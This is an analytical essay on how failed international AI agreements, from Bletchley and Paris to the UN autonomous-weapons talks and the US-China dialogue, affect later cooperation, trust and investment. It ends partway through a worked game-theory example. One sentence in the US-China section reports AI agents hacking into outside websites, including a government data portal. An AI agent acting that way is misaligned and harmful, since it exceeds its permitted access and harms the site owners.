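# How failed international AI agreements affect later cooperation, public trust and investment

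## What counts as a failed agreement, and how its effects can be measured

Since Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, governments have tried to reach international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) at further summits, at the United Nations and in direct talks between Washington and Beijing. Some of these attempts have failed. An international agreement counts as failed if states do not conclude it, if states it depends on refuse to join, or if it never takes effect, loses key members or lapses. Besides losing whatever the agreement would have done, governments may cooperate less afterwards, the public may lose confidence, and funders and investors may move their money.

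The AI Action Summit, held in Paris in February 2025, is a convenient example of a failed agreement. It closed with a joint declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, which the United States and Britain did not sign. The list of signatories published by the Prime Minister of Canada includes 58 countries, among them China, India and France, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission. The declaration had no legal force, so the two refusals changed nobody's obligations. Even so, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit*, the fact-checking charity Full Fact warned that Britain was putting at risk its credibility as a leader on safe AI. Testing that prediction requires deciding what kind of failure this was and which consequences to look for, and estimating what would have happened had both countries signed.

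### Treaties, declarations, signature and ratification

Under the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a treaty is a written agreement between states under international law, whatever its title. The states must intend it to create legal rights and duties. A declaration can therefore be a treaty, and the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* gives the 1984 Joint Declaration on Hong Kong, between Britain and China, as an example. But governments often choose the title "declaration" because they want to state aspirations without binding themselves, as they did in the Rio Declaration of 1992. The Paris text is a declaration of this more common kind, a joint statement with no legal force.

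States usually join a treaty in two steps. A representative signs the text, and the state later ratifies it, accepting its obligations. The interval gives the government time to win approval at home and pass any laws the treaty requires. Some treaties, mostly routine ones between two states, skip ratification and take effect on signature. Article 18 of the Vienna Convention obliges a state that has signed but not yet ratified a treaty to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join.

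Treaties with many members commonly enter into force only after a fixed number of states have ratified them, and some also require that particular kinds of state be among those ratifying. A treaty can therefore have a finished text and many ratifications but no legal effect. Once it is in force, its members must carry it out in good faith, but states outside the treaty have no obligations under it unless they consent.

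### Five kinds of failure

These steps give an agreement several places at which to fail.

- No text agreed: in November 2026 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty, could not agree to open negotiations on a binding treaty about autonomous weapons.
- Non-signature by a major power: the United States and Britain declined to endorse the Paris declaration that others adopted.
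- Signature without ratification: the United States signed the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, never ratified it, and later "unsigned" it.
- Withdrawal: North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it had joined.
- Lapse or neglect: the members let an agreement expire, or never put it to use. A possible case in the making is an emergency channel for reporting serious AI incidents, which American and Chinese officials discussed in September 2026. It was still not operating in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI).

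They differ mainly in what the state had promised beforehand. A state that withdraws goes back on a commitment around which others may have built their own policies. A state that refuses to sign has promised nothing, so its partners lose only the hope that it would join. A state that signs but does not ratify has shown willingness to continue and has taken on the limited duty of Article 18, but it has not accepted the treaty. When an agreement lapses, every party may have complied fully until its last day.

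Withdrawal is only loosely a broken promise, because most modern treaties contain a clause that lets members leave, usually after giving notice. The legal scholar Helfer (2005) argues in *Exiting Treaties* that a state that uses such a clause is in a different position from one that stays in and violates the terms. The departing state has acted lawfully and in public. It faces different sanctions and a different effect on its reputation, meaning what others believe about its reliability given its past conduct. It remains answerable for violations it committed before it left. Other governments may or may not hold the withdrawal against it.

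Much of the systematic evidence on failed agreements concerns withdrawal from treaties and organizations, whereas the Paris refusal was a decision not to sign a text with no legal force. If failures do harm mainly by damaging reputations, studies of withdrawal will overstate the harm from a refusal like the one in Paris. If agreements instead fail because interests have already diverged, and the failure itself changes little (the byproduct account), the kind of failure should matter less.

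Whether a real case counts as a failure can depend on the standard used. The autonomous weapons conference produced a mandate for a group of government experts to develop an instrument within two years and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) quotes Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, calling this a "significant achievement". The International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. Both judgements are reasonable. The conference failed by the standard of António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, who had wanted a binding instrument concluded by the end of 2026, but it made progress compared with more than ten years of earlier discussion that had never reached drafting. Anyone who compiles a list of failures has to fix the standard before looking at the aftermath.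 Otherwise they will count ambiguous cases as failures only when those cases turned out badly.

### Measuring cooperation

Cooperation after a failure can mean that states conclude further agreements, take part in them, or comply with them. Counting agreements is the easiest measure and probably the least informative. On 15 November 2026 the State Department announced that the United States and nine partners, including Britain, had signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. The United States and Britain had both refused to sign in Paris, so a simple count would treat the new declaration as a recovery. But it covers theft, smuggling and infrastructure security, and all ten signatories belong to Pax Silica, an American-led technology partnership without China. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson quoted by VOA objected to "closed, exclusive groupings" in the field. The declaration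 shows that cooperation grew among ten friendly states, but not whether it grew across the wider group that met in Paris. A count therefore needs to record who signs and on what subject.

Counts also miss unwritten agreements. Later the same week Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, and on 20 November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports him saying that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human being involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that none of the written statements released after the talks included this. A database built from published texts would therefore omit what Bessent ranked among the main achievements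 of the trip, while one built from officials' remarks would include it on the word of one side.

Even for Paris, sources disagree on the number of participants. The official list has 60 names, Computer Weekly counted 61 countries, and HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives 64 signatories. These differences hardly matter for Paris, where the identity of the two absentees matters far more than the total, but they would matter in a study that treated a fall of three or four signatures from one summit to the next as a sign of decline.

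Compliance is the hardest to observe. It requires verification, a way for parties to check that others keep an agreement, and terms definite enough to check. The Paris signatories listed "making innovation in AI thrive" among their priorities, and it is hard to imagine what would violate that. For declarations, new funding and institutions may be a better guide than compliance with the text. Mike Bracken, a partner at the consultancy Public Digital, told Computer Weekly in Paris that the new funds and bodies governments backed at the summit were far more important than the communiqué. By that measure, the summit did rather well despite the missing signatures.

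The results of all three measures depend on when they are taken. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's cultural organization, in the 1980s, returned in 2003, left in 2018, returned in 2023, and announced in 2025 that it would leave again. A study that ended in 1995 would have recorded the first departure as a lasting break.

### Measuring trust and investment

"Public trust" covers at least three attitudes: trust in AI itself (whether people think the technology is safe, or its developers competent), trust in institutions such as governments, international bodies and AI companies, and support for international agreements. A failed agreement could push these in different directions. For example, someone who watches a summit break down may lose trust in governments but become more convinced that the world needs a treaty. A survey with a single question about confidence would not distinguish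 these two effects.

Researchers measure these attitudes in two main ways. They can ask the public the same questions before and after a failure, or they can run a survey experiment, in which they tell randomly chosen groups either that an agreement failed or that it succeeded, and compare the groups' answers. Figures cited around summits often come from neither method. After the Paris summit, an AI expert from BCS, Britain's chartered institute for IT, cited a survey in which 88% of technology experts had said it was important for the British government to take a lead on global ethical standards. The survey dated from the year before the summit and polled specialists, so it is evidence of support for British leadership within one profession but cannot show that the refusal changed anyone's mind.

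Investment should also be divided into safety funding and commercial investment. Safety funding is public and philanthropic money for AI safety research, testing and oversight, while commercial investment is private capital spent on developing and deploying AI. A failed agreement might well move them in opposite directions. Investors who expected an accord to bring regulation may welcome its collapse, while a government that had budgeted for a joint testing programme may cancel its share. Safety funding could also rise if philanthropists decide to fund work that governments will not. Even if both moved in the same direction, adding them together would hide any change in safety funding, because commercial sums are so much larger. Computer Weekly reports that politicians and industry figures committed hundreds of billions to AI infrastructure at the summit where the declaration fell short.

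For companies with traded shares, economists use an event study. They estimate how a share normally moves with the market, use that to predict its return for the days around an announcement, and subtract the prediction from the actual return. They attribute the difference, called the "abnormal" return, to the news. This method measures only the effect of surprises. If traders already expected the United States to refuse, the share price would have adjusted before the refusal. Safety funding has no daily price, so researchers have to rely on budgets and grant records, which appear slowly and often reflect decisions made before the failure, and on pledges, which donors do not always honour.

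### The problem of common causes

If states cooperate less after an agreement fails, the cause may be the failure itself or whatever led to it. Agreements often fail because relations between the parties have already worsened or their interests have moved apart, and either would reduce later cooperation even if the agreement had gone through.

This is probably common. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) examined 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022. It found that the countries that left had often become outliers in their policy preferences, and that many were losing power relative to the other members. The Paris summit fits this pattern. There, the American vice-president, JD Vance, attacked "excessive regulation" and criticized cooperation with China. If his government then stayed out of other AI accords, those views would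 be enough to explain it, even if not signing in Paris had no effect.

The problem can be put exactly. For any agreement, let Y(1) be the amount of later cooperation if it fails and Y(0) the amount if it succeeds. Only one of the two ever happens. The average difference that a researcher sees between failed and successful agreements is then a sum of two parts:

E[Y(1) | failed] − E[Y(0) | succeeded] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | failed] + (E[Y(0) | failed] − E[Y(0) | succeeded])

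The first term on the right is the effect of failure on the agreements that failed. The bracketed term is the gap that would have existed even if every agreement had succeeded, and it can be the larger of the two. In an invented example, two friendly states conclude an agreement and then six more over the next five years, while two hostile states fail to conclude theirs and then conclude only two more. The raw difference is minus four agreements. If the hostile pair would have concluded only three more after a success, the effect of failure is minus one and the bracketed term is minus three.

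A common remedy is difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in the affected group with the change in an unaffected one. Suppose the hostile pair had concluded four agreements in the five years before the failure and the friendly pair six. The hostile pair's total then fell by two and the friendly pair's stayed the same, so the estimated effect is minus two. This is closer, but still twice the true figure, because relations between the hostile states were already deteriorating and they would have concluded one fewer agreement even without the failure. The method works only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without the failure, which is unlikely when one of them is a pair of states heading toward a diplomatic break.

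A common cause can also hide the harm done by a failed agreement. Rapid progress in AI may alarm governments into attempting an ambitious agreement that fails, and the same alarm may lead them to sign smaller ones. They might have signed more without the failure, so a lot of cooperation around that time does not show that the failure was harmless. The events of November 2026 could be read this way, since the supply-chain declaration, the Trump–Xi understanding and the disappointing end of the weapons conference all fell within a single week.

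Separating the effects of a failed agreement from the causes of its failure would require comparing negotiations with similar parties, relations and subjects, where one failed for an unrelated reason. Rough historical approximations include a treaty that falls one ratification short or a text that a single objector blocks. The weapons convention has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. When that happens, a researcher can compare later cooperation among the states that all wanted the text with cooperation among similar states whose text was adopted, because the veto did not arise from a quarrel among the supporters. The 2026 conference is a weak candidate for this comparison. About 100 countries favoured binding rules, but Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* names the United States, Russia and Israel among the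 opponents, which looks much more like a real division of interests than an accident of procedure.

Researchers have studied the question through theory, laboratory experiments on bargaining and broken promises, statistics on states that leave treaties and organizations, historical cases from arms control and climate policy, surveys, studies of markets and funding, and the short record of AI diplomacy. None of these is enough alone. The experiments that can assign failure at random involve individuals with little at stake, and the evidence about real governments almost never includes cases that differ only in whether an agreement failed.

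## What followed the AI agreements that fell short, 2023 to 2026

Most AI diplomacy has taken place in the past three years, in four series of talks: general summits on AI, summits on its military uses, United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, and direct talks between the United States and China. In each series, a major power has rejected a text or let talks lapse, and the governments have since met again.

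### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

In November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States, Britain and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. They acknowledged that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm, whether intended or not, and agreed to keep meeting. Britain, which hosted the meeting, also commissioned a scientific review of the risks. This became the International AI Safety Report, which the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs.

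The first refusal came six months later, at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and attracted little attention. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU endorsed a statement on AI safety. China took part in the summit but did not endorse the statement. It stayed in the summit series and signed the declaration issued at the next one, in Paris.

The positions reversed in Paris in February 2025, when China signed and the United States and Britain did not. Vance's speech had left little doubt that the United States objected to regulation. The British government said it agreed with much of the text but found too little practical clarity on global governance and too little on the harder questions of national security. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington.

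Some critics of the Paris text wanted more safety rules than it offered. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, had urged governments not to sign because it thought the text neglected those dangers. Governments can therefore refuse to sign a declaration because they want a stronger one, and counting signatures does not distinguish them from governments that want no agreement at all.

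Britain's later actions fit its explanation fairly well. Three days after the summit, it changed the name of the government body that tests advanced AI models from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. It later signed the next text in the series and a text on military AI that the United States refused to sign.

India hosted the next summit in February 2026. More than 80 countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, the first summit text since Bletchley that the United States, Britain and China had all signed. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said at the summit that the Trump administration still rejected global governance of AI. Signing committed the administration to little, because the declaration consisted largely of voluntary initiatives in areas such as access to AI and skills.

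The number of countries signing rose from 28 at Bletchley to 58 in Paris and more than 80 in New Delhi. Britain had invited a small group, while France and India invited far more countries, so the increase reflects the guest lists at least as much as any growth in agreement.

### The military AI summits

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain began in The Hague in February 2023 with a short call to action that both the United States and China supported. In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 states, including the United States but not China, endorsed a nonbinding "blueprint for action". At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the text, Asia Financial reported, and the United States and China both declined.

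The signatories, including Britain, Canada, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine, agreed to 20 principles. They affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, encouraged clear chains of command and sharing information on national oversight, and stressed risk assessment, testing and training personnel. This text was not legally binding either, but it was more concrete than the Seoul blueprint.

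Asia Financial's account of the reasons comes from delegates and advisers, not from the American or Chinese government. Several delegates said that tension between the United States and its European allies, and uncertainty about the future of those relations, had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. The Netherlands signed, but its defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits on military AI but fear limiting themselves while adversaries do not. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research who advised on the process, said that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies.

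Endorsements fell by about 40% between Seoul and A Coruña, but if Afina is right, some of the missing states would have refused the A Coruña text in 2024 too. That part of the fall reflects what the text required of states rather than a loss of willingness to cooperate. The transatlantic explanation comes closer to supporting the erosion argument, because it says that governments held back in response to another state's behaviour. However, the delegates were talking about the whole relationship, including trade and defence, and the refusal in Paris was at most a small part of it.

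The positions of the three powers on the six texts since Bletchley were as follows.

| Text | Date | Countries endorsing | United States | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | 28 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul ministerial statement | May 2024 | 27 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seoul military blueprint | September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paris declaration | February 2025 | 58 | No | No | Yes |
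| A Coruña military text | February 2026 | 35 | No | Yes | No |
| New Delhi declaration | February 2026 | More than 80 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The two texts of February 2026 are the most informative to compare. The same American administration refused one and endorsed the other within about two weeks, so a general hostility to signing international agreements cannot explain both decisions. The difference in content probably does, since the text it refused set out principles for the conduct of armed forces and the one it endorsed required very little.

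### The autonomous weapons talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014. In December 2021 a conference of the members failed to open negotiations on a treaty, as the 2026 conference also did, although many members wanted one. Nearly five years have passed since the 2021 conference, so its aftermath offers some evidence of what can follow such a failure.

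After the failure, work on the subject expanded in two forums. Some supporters took it to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough to pass a resolution, and in December 2024 the Assembly voted 166 to 3 to hold consultations in New York. In the original forum, the convention's members told their expert group in 2023 to draft elements of a possible instrument, which was more than they had managed before 2021. Neither forum had produced a treaty by the time the members met again in November 2026.

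At that meeting, seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed negotiating rules that could prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. On 21 November the conference instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Activists blamed military powers such as Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language, and advocacy groups singled out Russia for obstruction. Russia has long argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. The United States had already opposed a binding treaty in 2021, under Joe Biden, and proposed a voluntary code of conduct.

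Nakamitsu praised the result but conceded that it could be viewed positively or negatively. Beatrice Fihn, who founded the advocacy group Lex International, saw the decision as a two-year delay, and the coalition Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". Guterres, who had set the 2026 deadline, leaves office at the end of the year.

In November, supporters of a treaty agreed to continue talks within the convention. They could still leave and negotiate among themselves, as other groups of states did for landmines and cluster munitions. That would be a clear case of forum shifting, the transfer of a stalled negotiation to another body.

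### Talks between the United States and China

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of the technology, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and did not hold a second round. The most concrete understanding of the period came in November 2024, when Biden and Xi met in Lima and agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting.

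Officials tried again nearly two years later, on 20 September 2026, when US Treasury Secretary Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal left out chip export controls, which had divided the two sides in Geneva. The officials met during wider trade negotiations, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchange as candid and constructive.

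Within a week Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to set up the incident channel and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, though they did not quite agree on what to call it. The White House said the leaders would use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's statement, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, uses "China-US AI Dialogue". UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from a Taiwanese newspaper group, calls the September meeting the first AI dialogue between the two countries, which suggests how little lasting effect the Geneva round had.

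The White House said the new dialogue would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but the dialogue is a separate exchange, which Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng had led in September. UDN gives 27 November as the confirmed date for the next round. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month. The two governments had not yet held the exchange at that point, but their deadline had not passed.

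China and the United States still have much to settle. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, cites someone on the Chinese negotiating side as saying that time was very short in September and that the two countries planned to discuss specifics in November. The commentary proposes that they first agree on what counts as a serious risk or a severe loss of control over a model, then decide which incidents each must report, how quickly, and what happens if one of them does not. It also calls for more countries to have a voice. Stephen Wu, founder of the investment fund Carthage Capital, raised a similar difficulty, telling the news agency AFP that a hotline depends on how the text defines an "incident" and on who is at each end.

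The Shenzhen understanding on human control of military AI is even vaguer. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. The two governments would also have to decide which operations count as "major". The understanding covers a broader subject than the 2024 Lima agreement but is a weaker commitment, because in Lima both governments at least wrote down what they had agreed.

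Rivalry continued throughout. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left the chip dispute unresolved. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more leeway to allow such talks. Chan thought an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. If he is right about Trump, the dialogue resumed more because of the president's view of the competition than because of anything that happened in Geneva in 2024.

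### What continued or began alongside

When the United States and Britain refused to sign in Paris, several other arrangements were already under way, including the network of AI safety institutes. The network grew out of the Seoul summit and first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. They gave it the technical job of sharing research, testing models jointly, working towards common guidance on risk assessment, and helping other countries take part. The network makes no rules, and China is not a member.

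The network survived the Paris summit. The United States renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and in December the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. That appointment is some evidence against Full Fact's warning about British credibility, because Britain's partners in the most technical part of AI safety cooperation accepted it in that role ten months after it refused to sign the Paris text. But the network is a small group of mostly friendly governments, so their acceptance does not establish what the other Paris signatories thought of Britain.

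Testing has continued under the new names, though they do mark a change of emphasis. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI announced agreements in May 2026 to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, after similar agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. It also describes a June 2026 executive order that set up a voluntary scheme for government access to unreleased models. The order gave the lead to the Treasury and the security agencies, and left CAISI's parent body with a consultative role.

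The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with more members than the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Unlike the summit texts, it is a treaty, which commits its parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The United States, Britain and the EU all signed on the first day. The convention takes effect only after five ratifications, including at least three by Council members. The Biden administration signed for the United States, so the signature does not indicate what the later administration that refused the Paris text would accept.

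The UN's two AI bodies also originated in a decision that predates Paris, the Global Digital Compact of September 2024. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and a three-year remit. Its members took up their posts in February 2026 over American objections, and its first report came out that summer. The co-chairs, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations, arguing that these would politicize the panel's evidence. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, and all 193 member states were entitled to a seat. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

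In consultations before the Geneva session, governments ranked help building national capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. The dialogue meets again in New York in May 2027 and has no mandate beyond that. Tanner and colleagues also summarize a July discussion among experts who spoke on condition of anonymity. Some thought the Geneva session was a real opening for countries of the Global South, while others found it abstract. They doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China cooperated on specific issues.

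Two groups formed after Paris. The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths. Ten partners, including Germany, the Netherlands and the EU, joined in June 2026, bringing the total to 24 signatories. At the same meeting, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement favouring economic growth through AI. The experts in the July discussion complained that Pax Silica had no public framework or roadmap. They added that many signatories wanted reassurance about their access to American models after Washington delayed the release of one, so some governments may have joined more out of dependence than agreement.

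China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries had signed the founding agreement by August 2026. The experts noted that few African and no Western countries had signed, and regarded the effort as more about appearances than commitments. Some worried that the two groups would split AI governance into American and Chinese camps. *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation*, a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, repeats the Chinese foreign ministry's objection to exclusive groupings. It also cites the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, which observed that many middle powers decline to choose sides and are "joining everything".

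### Did cooperation erode, or did it move?

One reading of these events is that failure eroded cooperation, because other governments expected less of joint agreements and put less into them once major powers had refused a text. The best evidence is A Coruña, where few governments signed and delegates hesitated because they were uncertain about the United States. The softened mandate on autonomous weapons also supports this reading, as does the experience of the G7, the group of large advanced democracies. In May 2026 the G7 updated a reporting framework for AI developers known as the Hiroshima AI Process, but in June its leaders left the process out of their summit texts.

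Germany, the Netherlands and the EU all signed the Paris text that the United States and Britain refused, and sixteen months later all three joined a partnership that the United States leads. This counts against the reading that refusing damaged the two countries' reputations, because such damage should have made the signatories warier of those two in particular. The three may have held the refusal against the United States and joined anyway because they needed chips and models, in which case the damage was real but too small to outweigh an ordinary economic interest.

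AI100, a Stanford University project that periodically reviews the effects of AI on society, gave a harsher assessment. Its November 2026 report found that international talks on AI safety had brought no progress, according to Kommersant's *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса* (2026), which relies on an account in the Japanese newspaper Yomiuri. The report criticizes the declarations for having no legal force or normative effect, and describes a shift in the discussions from safety to economic benefits. But the first criticism applies as much to the Bletchley declaration, which everyone signed, as to the Paris one. If the declarations were weak from the start, the refusals to sign could not have weakened them much.

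The other reading, that failure moved cooperation to new forums, does not fit most of the candidates. A forum that resulted from failure should have begun after the old one stalled and should deal with roughly the same subject. The institute network, the Council of Europe convention and the plan for the UN bodies all came before Paris. Pax Silica came afterwards, but it deals with supply chains, and securing a supply of chips is not another way to manage the risks that the Bletchley signatories had in mind. China's organization also came afterwards, but China had signed in Paris and had no stalled text to replace.

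The US-China dialogue is a better candidate for cooperation that resulted from an earlier failure. It began after the earlier talks had lapsed, it concerns risk, and it involves the two countries whose cooperation matters most. But it also followed a summer in which OpenAI acknowledged that its AI agents had hacked into outside websites, including an Australian government data portal. Alarm at such events could have brought the two governments together even if no earlier agreement had failed.

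International cooperation on AI may have grown overall while weakening on commitments about dangerous models. Governments signed more AI texts with more partners in 2026 than in 2023, but a smaller share of what they signed was about safety. This does not show that the failed agreements caused either change.

The change of American government makes it especially hard to establish whether the Paris refusal affected later cooperation. Trump took office on 20 January 2025, three weeks before the Paris summit closed. The United States endorsed all three of the texts in the table that came before that date. Of the three that came after, it refused those from Paris and A Coruña and endorsed the one from New Delhi. Only A Coruña and New Delhi came after Paris, and two decisions are too few to separate the effect of the Paris refusal from the effect of the new administration. The byproduct account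 fits this record as well as either of the other readings, since an administration opposed to AI regulation would have refused some texts anyway.

China, which had the same leadership throughout, offers only a weak comparison with the United States, where the government changed. China endorsed one of the first three texts and two of the last three, so its record improved while the American record got worse. But the texts differed in subject and in how demanding they were, and China may have preferred the later general summits, which dealt less with safety. Three decisions in each period are too few to rule out this explanation.

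Much of the aftermath is also still to come. The second UN dialogue is due in May 2027, the experts on autonomous weapons have until 2028, and no message has yet been sent through the incident channel between Washington and Beijing. A clearer test may come if a later American administration again signs the kind of text that Biden's did. If other governments then hesitate to rely on its signature, the refusals of 2025 and 2026 will have weakened trust in American commitments even after the officials responsible left office.

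## Why a failure might harm, spare or help later cooperation

How much other governments trust a future American signature will depend on what they conclude from the earlier refusals. Theories of international cooperation differ on how a failed agreement affects later ones. In some, other states learn from the failure that a partner may be unreliable. In others, the failure only confirms what they already knew, or makes a better agreement possible.

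### Reputation and surprise

Guzman (2006), in *Reputation and International Law*, sets out a simple version of the reputational theory. A state that others believe will keep its promises can get more in exchange for them, so a good reputation is worth some sacrifice. Guzman supposes that a state with a good reputation will honour an agreement as long as the sacrifice required is no more than some amount X, while a state with a bad reputation will do so only up to a smaller amount, Y. Both kinds of state comply when the sacrifice is less than Y, and neither does when it is more than X. They behave differently only when it is between Y and X, so other governments can learn which kind they are dealing with only in those cases.

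Reputations respond only to surprises, so a violation everyone expected does no damage. Guzman gives the example of a state that neglects an environmental treaty during a civil war because parts of the country are unsafe for its inspectors. A state also gains nothing by keeping an easy promise. Iceland, for example, would earn no credit for honouring a pact not to invade Lesotho.

Guzman's theory is about obligations, and a state has none under a text it refuses to sign. Read strictly, the theory implies that the Paris refusals did not affect the American and British records of compliance. *Reputational Capital and the International Criminal Court* (2008), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, argues against Guzman that the United States lost standing as a law-abiding country simply by staying out of the court, and that a reputation for joining agreements is closely connected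 to one for keeping them. If so, refusing to sign can also damage a state's reputation, though the damage should still depend on how surprising the refusal is. Britain had started the summit series, so its refusal should have damaged its reputation more than the American refusal damaged that of the United States, provided that other governments had expected Britain to sign.

### One reputation or several

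In the traditional theory, each state has a single reputation, so breaking one promise makes all its others less credible. Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, argue that governments would be foolish to reason this way, because a state often keeps some kinds of agreement much more reliably than others. In the period they describe, the United States was behind on its United Nations dues but had paid its NATO bills, and officials at each organization cared about the record that affected them.

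Downs and Jones argue that the burden of compliance rises and falls with events such as recessions, and that a state abandons its least valuable agreements first. A broken agreement should therefore lower expectations only for the state's other agreements that are affected by similar events and that it values no more than the one it broke. When a small Haitian force turned American troops away from Port-au-Prince, an American official lamented the blow to his country's credibility. Downs and Jones doubt that anyone in Germany worried about the American commitment to defend it, since Germany obviously mattered more to the United States. Small states have more reason to watch how a partner treats others, because the partner is more likely to value them no more than the state it abandoned.

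By this reasoning, the refusal in Paris should have made governments less hopeful about other voluntary AI texts. They should have learned little from it about an incident channel with China, which Washington may value more. Downs and Jones expect the widest damage from broken trade and security agreements, because economic and military shocks disrupt many commitments at once. They expect the narrowest damage from broken environmental and human rights agreements.

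Guzman accepts that a state may have different reputations in different areas but denies that this makes reputation a weak incentive. If only a state's conduct in trade affects its reputation in trade, each trade violation damages that reputation more, so a state that hopes for further trade deals has a stronger reason to comply.

Downs and Jones also distinguish lost reputation from punishment, though the two can look similar in a count of agreements. A government that doubts its partner's reliability cuts cooperation where it is exposed to another breach, while one that wants to punish cuts cooperation where the offender will suffer most, even if it expects no further breach there. Downs and Jones class the sanctions on Iraq for violating weapons inspections as punishment, because they were an attempt to coerce Iraq into changing its behaviour.

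It is less clear how long a state's reputation stays damaged. Downs and Jones find few if any cases in which a state responded to a violation by abandoning a treaty and refusing ever to make a similar one. They illustrate why with an example in which oil producers agree to end their production limits permanently if any member cheats. One member cheats to pay for suppressing a rebellion, and unrestricted competition follows. Once that member has lost more than it gained by cheating, every member would be better off restoring the limits, so the threat of permanent punishment was never believable.

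A change of government may also shorten the damage. Downs and Jones make an exception to their theory for new regimes that seem to break sharply with the past, because their predecessors' records are a poor guide to how the new regimes will act. Goldfien, Joseph and McManus, in *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation*, attach reputations to individual leaders and argue that leaders' choices at home can shape those reputations perhaps as much as past foreign policy does. Their theory concerns behaviour in international crises. If it also applies to agreements, a leader's domestic record could lower expectations before any negotiation fails, and a successor could start with a cleaner record.

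Historians cannot easily settle whether governments reason like this, because leaders may judge an opponent's resolve by its past behaviour without saying so. Meeting minutes that don't mention that behaviour are therefore weak evidence that it did not matter. *What American Credibility Myth?*, a War on the Rocks article about military disputes, notes that sceptics often dismiss reputation after finding that leaders talked more about an opponent's strength and resolve than about its past behaviour.

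### A worked example

A repeated prisoner's dilemma with invented numbers shows precisely how surprise matters. Each period, two states choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns 3, and if both defect, each earns 1. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. Both have a discount factor of 0.6, so a payoff next period is worth 0.6 times the same payoff now.

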